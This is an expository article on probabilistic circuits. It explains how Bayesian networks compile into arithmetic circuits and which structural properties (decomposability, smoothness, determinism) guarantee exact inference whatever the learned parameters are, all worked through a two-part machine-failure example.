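# Whether compiled probabilistic circuits guarantee inference however their parameters are learned

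## Probabilistic models, queries and circuits

A probabilistic circuit represents a probability distribution as a network of additions and multiplications. Computer scientists use these circuits to answer questions about uncertain quantities exactly, whereas most other probabilistic models give only approximate answers or take very long to give exact ones. Some circuits are produced by a compiler, a program that translates an existing probabilistic model into a circuit, and others are learned from data. The layout of a circuit determines which questions it can answer in reasonable time, while its numerical parameters often come from training. It is not obvious how much the layout guarantees by itself and how much depends on the parameters, partly because "guarantee" has several meanings in this field.

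### A joint distribution and its queries

A joint distribution over several variables gives a probability to every complete assignment, which fixes the value of every variable. These probabilities add up to one. A Bayesian network represents such a distribution compactly. It consists of a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are the variables and whose arrows run from "parents" to "children", and a conditional probability table for each variable, which lists the probability of each value for each combination of the parents' values. The probability of a complete assignment is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

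Darwiche (2022), in *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits*, works with a network of three binary variables in which A is the parent of both B and C. He leaves the variables abstract. To make them concrete, let A be the age of a machine, new (a₁) or old (a₂), and let B and C record whether each of two parts fails (b₁, c₁) or works (b₂, c₂). One machine in ten is new. Each part fails with probability .1 in a new machine and .2 in an old one. These tables fix all eight probabilities of the joint distribution:

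| Machine | First part | Second part | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new | fails | fails | .1 × .1 × .1 | .001 |
| new | fails | works | .1 × .1 × .9 | .009 |
| new | works | fails | .1 × .9 × .1 | .009 |
| new | works | works | .1 × .9 × .9 | .081 |
| old | fails | fails | .9 × .2 × .2 | .036 |
| old | fails | works | .9 × .2 × .8 | .144 |
| old | works | fails | .9 × .8 × .2 | .144 |
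| old | works | works | .9 × .8 × .8 | .576 |

The simplest query returns the probability of one full assignment, which is a single row. A marginal query returns the probability of a partial assignment by summing over the unassigned variables. For example, the first part fails with probability .001 + .009 + .036 + .144 = .19. A conditional query divides one marginal by another. Given that the first part has failed, the machine is new with probability .01/.19, about .05, roughly half the initial chance of .10.

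Two further queries return a most probable assignment instead of a sum. The MPE query (for "most probable explanation") returns the most probable complete assignment given the evidence. Without evidence, this is an old machine with both parts working, which has probability .576. The other query returns the most probable values of only some variables, with the rest summed out, and these values can differ from those in the MPE. Suppose 40 per cent of machines are new and never fail, while the old ones fail half the time. The most probable complete assignment is then a new, working machine (.4, against .3 for each of the two old cases), but the most probable age is old, at .6. The names for these two queries vary between papers. Sidheekh and Natarajan (2024), in *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models*, use "maximum a posteriori" (MAP) for the MPE query, whereas Darwiche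 reserves MAP for the query about some of the variables and notes that others call it "partial MAP".

*Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) uses a medical example to illustrate why it is useful for one model to answer all of these queries. A joint distribution covers a patient's cerebral blood flow and twenty measurements from an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity). If two sensors drop out for one patient, the right prediction sums out the two missing measurements and conditions on the other eighteen. An ordinary neural classifier, which learns only the probability of a label given all of its input features, has no principled way to do this and cannot predict some features from others.

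### Easy to write down, hard to query

The table above has eight rows, and each additional binary variable doubles that number. A network of fifty binary variables, each with at most three parents, needs at most 400 table entries, because each variable needs only one probability per combination of its parents' values. It still defines a distribution over 2⁵⁰ complete assignments. If we add up the rows directly, a marginal that fixes one variable and leaves 49 open is a sum of 2⁴⁹ terms, over 500 trillion. With n binary variables, a marginal can involve up to 2ⁿ terms.

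More efficient methods avoid much of this work in many networks, but probably not in all. For models such as Bayesian networks, Darwiche reports that computing marginals is #P-complete and that the yes-or-no version of the MPE query is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, though finding one may take very long. #P is the class of corresponding problems that ask how many solutions exist. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the hardest problems in either class, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding the most probable values of only some variables is harder still (NP^PP-complete), because scoring even one candidate answer requires computing a marginal.

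These are worst-case results. The standard exact algorithms take time exponential in a network's treewidth, a measure of how densely its variables connect, so they run fast on sparse, tree-like networks. But an accurate model of a domain may well have a large treewidth. Peharz sums this up by saying that probabilistic models can be easy to represent but "hard to run". Neural generative models have the same problem. A normalizing flow, for instance, turns simple random noise into realistic samples through a chain of invertible functions. It can compute the exact density of a complete data point, but its marginals and conditionals remain hard to compute.

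The way out that Poon and Domingos (2012), in *Sum-Product Networks*, describe starts from school algebra. The marginal for a failing first part is a sum of four products, and these share factors:

.1 × .1 × (.1 + .9) + .9 × .2 × (.2 + .8) = .01 + .18 = .19

Each bracket adds up the two states of the second part once, so the other factors aren't repeated for each state. If regrouping can shrink an exponentially long sum to a polynomial number of additions and multiplications, the query becomes feasible. Exact inference in a given model amounts to finding this regrouping. Poon and Domingos proposed skipping that search by learning a model that already has the regrouped form.

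### Circuits

A circuit represents the regrouped computation as a graph. *Evaluating influence diagrams with decision circuits* (2012) defines an arithmetic circuit in the usual way, as a directed acyclic graph with a single root, whose leaves are constants or variables and whose other nodes each add or multiply. A circuit's size is its number of edges. In the variant Peharz uses, the constants are weights on the edges entering a sum node, and an input node can represent any simple distribution, such as a bell curve for a continuous measurement.

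For discrete variables the inputs are indicators. The indicator λ(b₁) is 1 if the value b₁ is compatible with the evidence and 0 if it is not. A variable about which nothing is known has all its indicators at 1. A circuit for the machine example is

.1 λ(a₁) [.1 λ(b₁) + .9 λ(b₂)] [.1 λ(c₁) + .9 λ(c₂)] + .9 λ(a₂) [.2 λ(b₁) + .8 λ(b₂)] [.2 λ(c₁) + .8 λ(c₂)]

Evaluation runs from the bottom up. To find the probability that the first part fails, we set λ(b₂) to 0 and every other indicator to 1. The two sum nodes for the first part then equal .1 and .2, and those for the second part both equal 1. The product nodes multiply their inputs, and the root returns .1 × .1 + .9 × .2 = .19. One pass visits each edge once, so the time it takes is proportional to the size of the circuit.

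With weights on the edges, this circuit has 16 edges, which is no improvement on a table of eight rows. But each further part of the machine adds only six edges to the circuit, while doubling the size of the table. A machine with thirty parts needs a circuit of 184 edges or a table of more than two billion rows. This example favors the circuit because the parts depend on each other only through the machine's age.

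Some circuits that store a distribution cannot answer queries about it. For example, one could build another circuit for the same three tables by writing each table as a sum of its entries, each multiplied by its indicators, and then multiplying the three sums. That circuit returns the right probability for all eight complete assignments. But for the probability that the first part fails, it returns 1 × .3 × 2 = .6 instead of .19, because it multiplies terms for a new machine with terms for an old one. In his survey, Darwiche distinguishes circuits that can only look up values from circuits that can also reason. The difference depends on whether the graph is decomposable, smooth and, for some queries, deterministic.

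### Structure, parameters and where circuits come from

Sidheekh and Natarajan define a probabilistic circuit as a pair of a graph and a set of parameters. The graph, with its input variables attached, is the structure, and the parameters are the weights and the numbers inside the input distributions. In the machine circuit, one can raise the failure rate of the first part in new machines from .1 to .6, and lower the weight beside it from .9 to .4, without changing the graph. The same pass then returns .1 × .6 + .9 × .2 = .24. This result is as correct for the new parameters as .19 was for the old ones, and data are needed to tell which is closer to the failure rate of real machines.

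One can check a compiled circuit's output against the model it was compiled from. A circuit whose structure was designed by hand or learned from data has no such outside standard, and Darwiche remarks that this has caused trouble when people state and evaluate claims about what these circuits compute. A mixed case matters most for the question of guarantees. A compiler can derive the structure from a model that someone wrote down but leave the parameters as symbols, and a learning algorithm then sets their values.

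The line of work began with Adnan Darwiche's arithmetic circuits. In *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013 on the online copy, but originally from 2000), Darwiche showed how to turn a Bayesian network into a polynomial whose values and derivatives answer a large family of queries. Poon and Domingos built on this in 2011 with sum-product networks, which did not require determinism and did not have to be compiled from a model. Darwiche's 2022 survey traces the design of circuit structures by hand to their work, and the learning of arithmetic circuits from data to a separate line of research. Related families developed in parallel, among them the probabilistic sentential decision diagram (PSDD), a circuit built on a compiled logical constraint. By 2020 a group at the University of California, Los Angeles had proposed "probabilistic circuits" as a common name for all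 of them, and Peharz stresses that the name consolidates existing models and does not introduce a new one. A narrower use of "arithmetic circuit" has spread since then, referring only to compiled circuits, which are normally decomposable, smooth and deterministic.

### Five things a guarantee could mean

Claims that circuits "guarantee inference" run together at least five promises.

The most common guarantee is that the circuit returns the exact answer to a query, up to rounding error, in time polynomial in its own size. Sidheekh and Natarajan define "tractable" this way and point out that it depends on the query, so a circuit can be tractable for marginals but intractable for the MPE. The guarantee does not limit how large the circuit can be.

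Coherence is a separate requirement that all answers follow from one joint distribution. Separately trained predictors do not guarantee this. For example, one could predict that 19 per cent of first parts fail, while two others predict 10 per cent in new machines and 12 per cent in old ones. These rates cannot all come from one joint distribution, because the overall rate must lie between the rates for new and old machines. Peharz shows that, within a single joint distribution, any sequence of summing out and conditioning that leads to the same query gives the same result.

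Some applications need certain states to have probability zero. Darwiche gives the example of routes on a map, with one binary variable per road segment. Most assignments to these variables correspond to scattered segments that do not form a route. A model trained on data may give such an assignment a probability of one in a million, but this is weaker than a structure that yields zero whatever the parameters are.

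People also expect the parameters to mean something. In the machine circuit, the weight .2 beside λ(b₁) is the failure rate of the first part in old machines, and an engineer could dispute it. Poon and Domingos interpret the weights of a sum node in a sum-product network as the probabilities of a hidden variable, and it may be hard to say what that variable stands for. Even in a compiled circuit, a weight may no longer have the meaning its label gives it once it has been learned in training.

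Finally, Peharz, who argues for circuits throughout, warns that if the model differs too much from reality, all inferences from it are worthless ("garbage in, garbage out").

Each of these has to be judged separately, since a circuit can satisfy one and fail another. Suppose that power surges sometimes destroy both parts of a machine at once, so that among machines of the same age, the two failures tend to occur together. The machine circuit has five free parameters, but no setting of them can reproduce this correlation, because its structure makes the parts independent once the age is known. Its answers would be exact, fast and consistent with one another, but its estimates of double failures would be wrong.

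## Compiling a Bayesian network into an arithmetic circuit

A compiler can derive the machine circuit from the network's three probability tables without using the numbers in them. It treats every table entry as a symbol, writes the whole distribution as one polynomial in these symbols, and regroups the polynomial into a small circuit. A user can fill in the numbers later and change them without recompiling. Many compilers do use the numbers because this can make the circuit far smaller, but the circuit is then correct for fewer parameter settings.

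### The network polynomial

Let θ(a₁) stand for the probability that a machine is new, θ(b₁|a₁) for the probability that the first part fails in a new machine, and so on for all ten table entries. In his differential approach, Darwiche gives each complete assignment one term, the product of its indicators and its matching table entries. The machine network has eight complete assignments and therefore eight terms:

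λ(a₁) λ(b₁) λ(c₁) θ(a₁) θ(b₁|a₁) θ(c₁|a₁) +  
λ(a₁) λ(b₁) λ(c₂) θ(a₁) θ(b₁|a₁) θ(c₂|a₁) +  
λ(a₁) λ(b₂) λ(c₁) θ(a₁) θ(b₂|a₁) θ(c₁|a₁) +  
λ(a₁) λ(b₂) λ(c₂) θ(a₁) θ(b₂|a₁) θ(c₂|a₁) +  
λ(a₂) λ(b₁) λ(c₁) θ(a₂) θ(b₁|a₂) θ(c₁|a₂) +  
λ(a₂) λ(b₁) λ(c₂) θ(a₂) θ(b₁|a₂) θ(c₂|a₂) +  
λ(a₂) λ(b₂) λ(c₁) θ(a₂) θ(b₂|a₂) θ(c₁|a₂) +  
λ(a₂) λ(b₂) λ(c₂) θ(a₂) θ(b₂|a₂) θ(c₂|a₂)

This is the network polynomial. Setting the indicators that contradict the evidence to 0 removes every term inconsistent with it, and the remaining terms add up to the probability of the evidence. Darwiche proves that this holds for all evidence and for every way of filling in the tables. Two networks with the same graph have the same polynomial, even if the numbers in their tables differ.

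No term contains the same symbol twice, so the polynomial is multilinear, meaning it is linear in each symbol when the others are fixed. It has one term for every complete assignment, so it is far too long to use directly in a large network. The compiler must find a shorter expression for the same function.

### Variable elimination as compilation

Variable elimination is a standard algorithm for computing marginals, and Darwiche turns it into a compiler by running it on symbols. The compiler first attaches an indicator to every table entry, so that θ(b₁|a₁) becomes θ(b₁|a₁) λ(b₁). Then it goes through the variables in a chosen order. For each variable, it multiplies together all the tables that mention the variable and adds up the rows that differ only in that variable's value. The single entry that remains after the last variable is the circuit.

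Take the order B, C, A. Only one table mentions B, so there is nothing to multiply, and adding up its rows leaves a table with one entry for each age:

- new: θ(b₁|a₁) λ(b₁) + θ(b₂|a₁) λ(b₂)
- old: θ(b₁|a₂) λ(b₁) + θ(b₂|a₂) λ(b₂)

Eliminating C gives two entries of the same form for the second part. All three remaining tables mention only A. Multiplying them and adding the row for new machines to the row for old ones gives

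θ(a₁) λ(a₁) [θ(b₁|a₁) λ(b₁) + θ(b₂|a₁) λ(b₂)] [θ(c₁|a₁) λ(c₁) + θ(c₂|a₁) λ(c₂)] +  
θ(a₂) λ(a₂) [θ(b₁|a₂) λ(b₁) + θ(b₂|a₂) λ(b₂)] [θ(c₁|a₂) λ(c₁) + θ(c₂|a₂) λ(c₂)]

This is the machine circuit with symbols in place of its numbers. It needs 19 additions and multiplications, while the eight-term polynomial needs 47.

Darwiche (2020), in *An Advance on Variable Elimination with Applications to Tensor-Based Computation*, traces the algorithm to two theorems. The first is that the order of summation does not affect the result, and the second is the distributive law, which allows a factor to move outside the sum over any variable it does not contain. Neither theorem depends on the values of the table entries, so the circuit equals the polynomial, and the guarantee holds, for every parameter setting.

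The order of elimination affects the size of the circuit. If the algorithm starts with A, it has to multiply all three tables together, so it still computes all eight products. For a machine with thirty parts, this first step would build a table of 2³¹ rows. The resulting circuit would be correct but too large to be practical.

### Changing the parameters afterwards

With the original numbers, the circuit returns .19 for a failure of the first part, as before. For a failure of both parts, λ(b₂) and λ(c₂) are 0 and the other indicators are 1. The brackets for new machines then equal .1 and .1, those for old machines equal .2 and .2, and the root returns

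.1 × .1 × .1 + .9 × .2 × .2 = .001 + .036 = .037

Suppose the owner replaces many old machines, so that half are now new. θ(a₁) and θ(a₂) both become .5, and the graph stays the same. The same evaluation for the first part gives .5 × .1 + .5 × .2 = .15.

| Query | 10% new | 50% new |
|---|---|---|
| First part fails | .19 | .15 |
| Both parts fail | .037 | .025 |
| Second part fails, given that the first has failed | .195 | .167 |

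No one had to compile anything for the last column.

The new numbers must form proper probability tables, in which the entries for each combination of parents' values add up to one. If someone raises θ(a₁) to .5 and leaves θ(a₂) at .9, the circuit still computes the polynomial correctly, but with all indicators at 1 it returns 1.4, which is not a probability.

*On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (Choi and Darwiche, 2017) proves that every Bayesian network has a deterministic, decomposable and smooth circuit whose only constants are the network's own table entries. The proof uses the network polynomial, which is already such a circuit, though an enormous one. Compilation is thus a search for a smaller circuit, and each number in the result comes from a known entry in the network's tables.

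### Many marginals from one backward pass

An upward pass through the circuit gives one marginal. An engineer who has seen the first part fail may want updated probabilities for the machine's age and every other part. With thirty parts, computing these one at a time would take about thirty passes, but Darwiche showed that two passes are enough to compute them all.

The upward pass computes the value of every node. A second pass, from the root down, computes the partial derivative of the circuit's output with respect to each node's value. The root's derivative is 1. Each child of a sum node receives the sum node's derivative unchanged, and each child of a product node receives the product node's derivative multiplied by the values of the other children. If a node has several parents, their contributions are added. In neural networks, this procedure is called backpropagation.

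Suppose the first part has failed, so that λ(b₂) is 0 and the output is .19. The indicator λ(c₁) feeds into two brackets. The bracket for new machines has derivative .1 × .1 = .01, and the one for old machines has .9 × .2 = .18. Multiplying each by the failure rate of the second part gives .01 × .1 + .18 × .2 = .037, which is the probability that both parts fail. The same pass produces the derivatives for all the other indicators:

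| Indicator | Derivative | What it equals |
|---|---|---|
| λ(a₁) | .01 | probability that the machine is new and its first part fails |
| λ(a₂) | .18 | probability that the machine is old and its first part fails |
| λ(b₁) | .19 | probability that the first part fails |
| λ(b₂) | .81 | probability that the first part works |
| λ(c₁) | .037 | probability that both parts fail |
| λ(c₂) | .153 | probability that the first part fails and the second works |

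Darwiche proves that, in general, the derivative with respect to a value's indicator is the probability of that value together with the evidence, leaving out any evidence about the same variable. Dividing by the output of .19 turns the entries for A and C into conditional probabilities. Given the failure, for example, the machine is new with probability .053 and the second part fails with probability .195. The entry for λ(b₂) is the output the circuit would have returned had the first part worked.

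The output also has derivatives with respect to the parameters, which in the same example are .1 for θ(a₁) and .2 for θ(a₂). If the share of new machines rises by .4 and the share of old ones falls by .4, the output changes by .4 × .1 − .4 × .2 = −.04, from .19 to .15. This matches the second evaluation above exactly, because the polynomial is linear in the entries of any one table.

Darwiche uses the derivatives to calculate how much a parameter must change to alter a conclusion. In his example, a fault has probability .59 in the network, but an expert believes the probability should be at most .5. The fault is less likely under a certain condition, whose probability is initially .3 and would have to rise to about .43 to match the expert's belief. Darwiche assumes that the network's structure is correct, which the derivatives cannot test.

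The two passes together send two messages along each edge, so the total time is proportional to the size of the circuit. The second pass can also bound the rounding error in the output that comes from the computer's limited precision, without using extra memory.

### Two routes to a circuit

Recording the steps of an elimination is one way to obtain a circuit. The jointree algorithm, another inference method, already contains one. It groups the variables into overlapping clusters and arranges the clusters in a tree. Each variable must appear with all its parents in at least one cluster, and a variable in two clusters must also appear in every cluster between them. The machine network needs two clusters, one containing A and B and the other A and C. The algorithm sends tables of numbers along the tree, first towards a chosen root cluster and then away from it.

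Park and Darwiche, in *A Differential Semantics for Jointree Algorithms*, prove that these messages evaluate and differentiate an arithmetic circuit. Each combination of values in a cluster corresponds to a product node, and each combination of values of the variables that two neighboring clusters share corresponds to a sum node. Messages towards the root carry the values of the sum nodes, and messages away from it carry their derivatives. For the machine network, this gives eight product nodes, two sum nodes for the two ages and one for the output. The circuit has 36 edges, compared with 34 for the one from variable elimination when the parameters count as inputs. Since the tree depends only on the network's graph, this circuit is also valid for every parameter setting.

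The second method encodes the network as a logical formula. Chavira and Darwiche (2008), in *On probabilistic inference by weighted model counting*, explain it on almost the same network, but with three values for C instead of two. Each indicator and each table entry becomes a proposition, so the two-valued machine network has six propositions for indicators and ten for table entries. The formula requires each variable to have exactly one value, and the proposition for a table entry to be true exactly when the matching indicators are. For instance, θ(b₁|a₁) is true if and only if λ(a₁) and λ(b₁) are both true.

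A model of a formula is a truth assignment that satisfies it. The sixteen propositions allow 65,536 truth assignments, but only eight are models of this formula, one for each row of the joint distribution. Each true proposition for a table entry has that entry as its weight, everything else has weight 1, and the weight of a model is the product of these weights. The model for an old machine with two failed parts makes θ(a₂), θ(b₁|a₂) and θ(c₁|a₂) true, so its weight is .9 × .2 × .2 = .036. Evidence sets the weight of every indicator it contradicts to 0. If the evidence is that both parts have failed, two models keep a positive weight, and their weights add up to .001 + .036 = .037. Computing a marginal is therefore weighted model counting, which means adding up the weights of all models.

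Listing the models one by one would be as slow as adding up the rows of the joint distribution. A program called a knowledge compiler avoids this. Many such compilers record an exhaustive search, as Darwiche describes in his survey. The program picks a proposition, tries it as true and as false, simplifies the formula each time, and handles parts separately once they no longer share any propositions. In the machine example, once λ(a₁) is set to true or false, the rest of the formula splits into one part about B and another about C. The record of this search is a circuit of logical ANDs and ORs. Replacing each OR with an addition, each AND with a multiplication, and the propositions with their indicators and parameters gives the same regrouped expression as variable elimination.

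This process is needlessly long for eight rows, but it helps on larger networks because solvers for logical formulas are very good at discarding impossible combinations early. In his survey, Darwiche judges the direct methods simpler but usually less effective, with some exceptions. In *Compiling Bayesian Networks Using Variable Elimination*, Chavira and Darwiche (2007) made one direct method more effective by running variable elimination on more structured representations of the tables. On the networks they tested, this exploited regularities in the numbers as effectively as the best search-based methods, and it sometimes compiled much faster.

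### What compilation costs

The time and memory variable elimination needs depend on the largest table it builds. The width of an elimination order is the number of variables in that table minus one, and the treewidth of a network is the smallest width that any order achieves. For the order B, C, A, the largest table covers two variables, so the width is 1 however many parts the machine has. Darwiche proves that for n variables and an order of width w, both the compilation time and the size of the circuit are O(n exp(w)), so they grow in proportion to the number of variables but exponentially with the width.

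A network can have small tables and a large treewidth. For example, suppose 900 binary variables form a 30-by-30 grid, and each variable's parents are its neighbors above and to the left, if it has them. The tables need at most 3,600 numbers, but the treewidth is at least 30, and 2³⁰ is more than a billion.

According to Chavira and Darwiche's account of model counting, standard algorithms take time that grows as n2ʷ in the best case as well as the worst, because they use only the graph. Methods that also use the numbers in the tables have this growth only in the worst case. Park and Darwiche cite real networks with treewidths of up to 60 for which such a method produced circuits of a few thousand nodes. A table over 60 binary variables would have more than 10¹⁸ entries.

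In other cases, the size of the compiled circuit can still be exponential in the treewidth, and the compiler may run out of memory. If compilation succeeds, users can spread the computation spent on it over all later queries to the circuit.

### Circuits that depend on the numbers

Compilers exploit several kinds of regularity in the tables. A zero removes every product that contains it, and equal entries can share a node. *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* defines a third kind, independences that hold only when certain other variables have particular values. A network's graph cannot express these, but they appear as repeated numbers in its tables.

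All of these shrink the circuit by building a fact about the numbers into its graph. Suppose the first part never fails in a new machine. Then θ(b₁|a₁) is 0 and θ(b₂|a₁) is 1, the first bracket reduces to λ(b₂), and the circuit becomes

θ(a₁) λ(a₁) λ(b₂) [θ(c₁|a₁) λ(c₁) + θ(c₂|a₁) λ(c₂)] +  
θ(a₂) λ(a₂) [θ(b₁|a₂) λ(b₁) + θ(b₂|a₂) λ(b₂)] [θ(c₁|a₂) λ(c₁) + θ(c₂|a₂) λ(c₂)]

This circuit has 28 edges instead of 34. For a failure of the first part, it returns .9 × .2 = .18, which is correct as long as new machines never have this fault. The share of new machines and the other remaining entries can still change freely.

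Suppose repair records show that the first part does fail in one new machine out of ten. In the general circuit, the owner sets θ(b₁|a₁) to .1 and θ(b₂|a₁) to .9 and gets .19. The simplified circuit has no input for either number, so it still returns .18. It puts the probability of a double failure at .036 instead of .037, and the probability that a machine with a failed first part is new at 0 instead of about .05. The obvious check of setting all indicators to 1 does not reveal the error, because the simplified circuit still returns exactly 1. Training cannot correct the error either, because a new machine with a failed first part has probability zero under every setting of the remaining parameters.

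Setting an entry to zero in the general circuit does not cause this problem, because the entry remains an input. The backward pass can still compute how sensitive the output is to it. With θ(b₁|a₁) at 0 and a failed first part as evidence, the derivative for this entry is .1, so raising the entry to .1 adds .1 × .1 = .01 to the output, which is the difference between .18 and .19. Park and Darwiche point out that an older formula for this derivative divides by the entry, so it fails when the entry is zero.

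Merging equal table entries restricts the circuit in a similar way. Suppose a fourth variable records whether the machine stops, and both parts are its parents. If the machine stops with probability .95 whenever the first part has failed, regardless of the second, a compiler can use one node for two table entries. Later data might put the probability at .99 when both parts have failed and .90 when only the first has, but the circuit cannot represent this difference because it has a single input for both entries.

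Park and Darwiche give an extreme case, a network in which every pair of variables is connected and every table entry is ½. With twenty binary variables, it has over a million free parameters, and any jointree for it has a cluster containing all twenty variables. But its polynomial factors into (½)²⁰ times twenty sums, each of one variable's two indicators. The resulting circuit is tiny, but it is correct only when every parameter is ½.

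The scope of a compiled circuit's guarantee therefore depends on which facts about the probabilities its compiler used, and this can depend on the encoding. For example, *An Improved CNF Encoding Scheme for Probabilistic Inference*, by Bart, Koriche and colleagues, shortens the logical formula by leaving the most frequent probability in each table implicit. Changing the tables can change which probability is most frequent, and so require a new formula.

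A modeler who plans to learn the parameters later can avoid most of this by telling the compiler which entries are certain and keeping the unknown ones as symbols, as Darwiche describes in his survey. A zero is safe to build in if it follows from how a device works or from a logical constraint on the possible states, but not if it only means that nobody has yet seen a certain failure. Keeping entries as symbols can make the circuit larger, because most methods need the actual zeros to save any space, although Darwiche's 2020 algorithm can also exploit functional dependencies whose values are still unknown.

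## Which structural properties guarantee which queries

The circuit that multiplies the machine's three probability tables gives wrong marginals, while the compiled circuit gives correct ones using the same numbers. The two circuits arrange their sums and products differently, and four properties describe the arrangements that allow fast exact queries. Three of these properties concern a node's scope, which is the set of variables that appear at or below it.

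### Four properties

Without the second part, the machine circuit has two variables, the age A and the state B of the first part:

.1 λ(a₁) [.1 λ(b₁) + .9 λ(b₂)] + .9 λ(a₂) [.2 λ(b₁) + .8 λ(b₂)]

A circuit is **decomposable** if the children of every product node have disjoint scopes. This one is, because each product node multiplies an age indicator by a bracket that mentions only the first part. The product of the two tables is not:

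[.1 λ(a₁) + .9 λ(a₂)] × [.1 λ(a₁) λ(b₁) + .9 λ(a₁) λ(b₂) + .2 λ(a₂) λ(b₁) + .8 λ(a₂) λ(b₂)]

Both factors depend on the age. If the first part has failed and the age is unknown, the factors equal 1 and .3, so the circuit returns their product, .3, instead of the correct .19. The extra .11 comes from terms that mix the two ages, such as .1 λ(a₁) × .2 λ(a₂) λ(b₁), which are zero only when the age is known.

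A circuit is **smooth** if the children of every sum node have the same scope. Choi and Darwiche give a small example without probabilities, λ(a₁) λ(b₁) + λ(a₂), which equals 0 for the complete assignment a₁ with b₂ and 1 for the other three. The values of the two assignments that contain a₂ add up to 2, but the circuit returns 1 for a₂ because its second child does not contain B and so counts the two assignments as one. Replacing λ(a₂) with λ(a₂) [λ(b₁) + λ(b₂)] makes the circuit smooth and gives 2. The added bracket equals 1 for every complete assignment, so the circuit's values for complete assignments stay the same. The same repair works in any circuit, in time at most proportional to its size multiplied by the number of variables.

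A circuit is **deterministic** if, for any complete assignment, at most one child of each sum node is non-zero. In the machine circuit, one child of the root contains λ(a₁) and the other λ(a₂), and a machine cannot have both ages. For a circuit without this property, suppose nobody can observe the age. Setting both age indicators to 1 for good leaves a circuit over the two parts B and C:

.1 [.1 λ(b₁) + .9 λ(b₂)] [.1 λ(c₁) + .9 λ(c₂)] + .9 [.2 λ(b₁) + .8 λ(b₂)] [.2 λ(c₁) + .8 λ(c₂)]

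The circuit is still decomposable and smooth. But if both parts fail, both children of the root are non-zero, contributing .001 and .036.

**Structured decomposability** requires all product nodes to split their scopes according to one fixed binary tree, the vtree, whose leaves are the variables. Each product node has two children, and some branching point of the tree must separate their scopes. Two variables can be separated in only one way, so every decomposable circuit over two variables has this property. A counterexample needs three:

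½ p(A) q(B, C) + ½ r(B) s(A, C)

Here p, q, r and s are any distributions over the variables in their parentheses. The first product separates A from B and C, the second separates B from A and C, and no single tree contains both splits. The full machine circuit does follow one tree, which first separates A from B and C, then B from C.

### Why one pass gives any marginal

Decomposability and smoothness allow the sum over the unobserved variables to move down through the graph to the inputs, where it is trivial to compute.

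Take a sum node with children N₁, N₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Let y be the observed values in its scope and z the unobserved ones. Changing the order of addition gives

Σ_z [w₁ N₁(y, z) + w₂ N₂(y, z) + …] = w₁ Σ_z N₁(y, z) + w₂ Σ_z N₂(y, z) + …

Smoothness ensures that every child depends on all of z, so the same sum applies to each child. If a child did not depend on some binary variable in z, summing over that variable would double the child's value, and an ordinary evaluation of the circuit would leave out this factor of two.

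Now take a product node with children N and M. Let u be the unobserved variables in the scope of N and v those in the scope of M. By decomposability, M does not change when u changes, so it can move outside the sum over u, and likewise for N and v:

Σ_u Σ_v N(u) M(v) = [Σ_u N(u)] × [Σ_v M(v)]

If the children shared a variable, this step would fail, because the sum of N(a) M(a) over a is generally not the product of the two separate sums.

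Repeating these two steps from the root downwards leaves only sums over single inputs. The indicator λ(b₁) is 1 when B = b₁ and 0 when B = b₂, so its sum over B is 1. Setting the indicators of an unobserved variable to 1 therefore gives the exact marginal. One upward pass computes this marginal, visiting each edge once.

For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums. In Peharz's treatment, a Gaussian input over a single unobserved variable contributes 1. If an input is a Gaussian over several variables, deleting the unobserved ones from its mean vector and covariance matrix gives its marginal.

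The argument does not depend on the values of the weights. If a circuit is decomposable and smooth, one pass therefore computes the exact sum or integral of its function over any set of unobserved variables, for any non-negative weights and any non-negative, integrable inputs that give the circuit a positive, finite total Z. Dividing by Z gives the exact marginal of the distribution that the circuit defines. The pass is fast only if the marginals of the inputs themselves are also easy to compute. Training can pick any of these parameter settings, including very bad ones, without affecting the guarantee.

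The total Z is 1 if every input is a proper distribution and the weights at every sum node add up to one. Peharz shows that requiring this costs nothing, since one upward sweep can normalize the weights of any decomposable and smooth circuit without changing its graph or its distribution. Rescaling each node separately does not work. Consider

2 λ(a₁) [3 λ(b₁) + λ(b₂)] + λ(a₂) [λ(b₁) + λ(b₂)]

The total is 8 + 2 = 10, so a₁ has probability .8. Rescaling the root's weights of 2 and 1 on their own would give a₁ a probability of two thirds. The correct sweep divides the first bracket by its total, 4, and multiplies the weight above it by 4. It does the same for the second bracket, whose total is 2. The root's weights are then 8 and 2, which the sweep rescales to .8 and .2.

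### Conditionals, means and covariances

A conditional probability is a ratio of two marginals, so two passes are enough. For many queries with the same evidence, one can instead build a circuit for the conditional distribution. Peharz's construction keeps the graph the same, multiplies each weight of a sum node by the probability that the corresponding child gives to the evidence, and rescales the node's weights to add up to one. If the first part has failed, the root's weights of .1 and .9 become .1 × .1 = .01 and .9 × .2 = .18, which rescale to .053 and .947. The second part then fails with probability .053 × .1 + .947 × .2 = .195, as before.

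Means and covariances also need only decomposability and smoothness. The mean at a sum node is the weighted average of its children's means, and a product node just lists the means of its children side by side. Covariances need one more step, because a sum node can make variables depend on each other even if they are independent within each child. Count a failure as 1 and a working part as 0. Among machines of the same age, the two parts have covariance 0. But both parts have a mean of .1 in new machines and .2 in old ones, compared with .19 overall, so their covariance across all machines is

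.1 × (.1 − .19)² + .9 × (.2 − .19)² = .0009

This equals .037 − .19 × .19, the probability of a double failure minus the value it would have if the parts were independent.

### Where the guarantee stops

Negative weights don't interfere with the addition, since sums pass down through the graph whatever the signs. They can, however, stop the result from being a distribution. Take

1.5 [.1 λ(b₁) + .9 λ(b₂)] − .5 [.4 λ(b₁) + .6 λ(b₂)]

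The weights add up to 1, and the circuit returns 1 when both indicators are 1. But it returns .15 − .20 = −.05 for a failure and 1.05 for a working part. Peharz uses the term "non-probabilistic" for circuits whose weights can be positive or negative. Such circuits have other uses. For example, he and his colleagues computed the exact average output of one under random input noise, and used that average to guarantee the circuit's robustness against manipulated inputs.

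The total can be infinite only if some variable has infinitely many possible values, as a continuous variable does. Suppose one child of a sum node depends on a temperature reading and another does not. If the reading can be any real number, the second child contributes the same positive amount at every temperature, so its integral is infinite and no rescaling can turn the sum into a distribution. Peharz notes that a non-smooth circuit either has this defect or can be made smooth.

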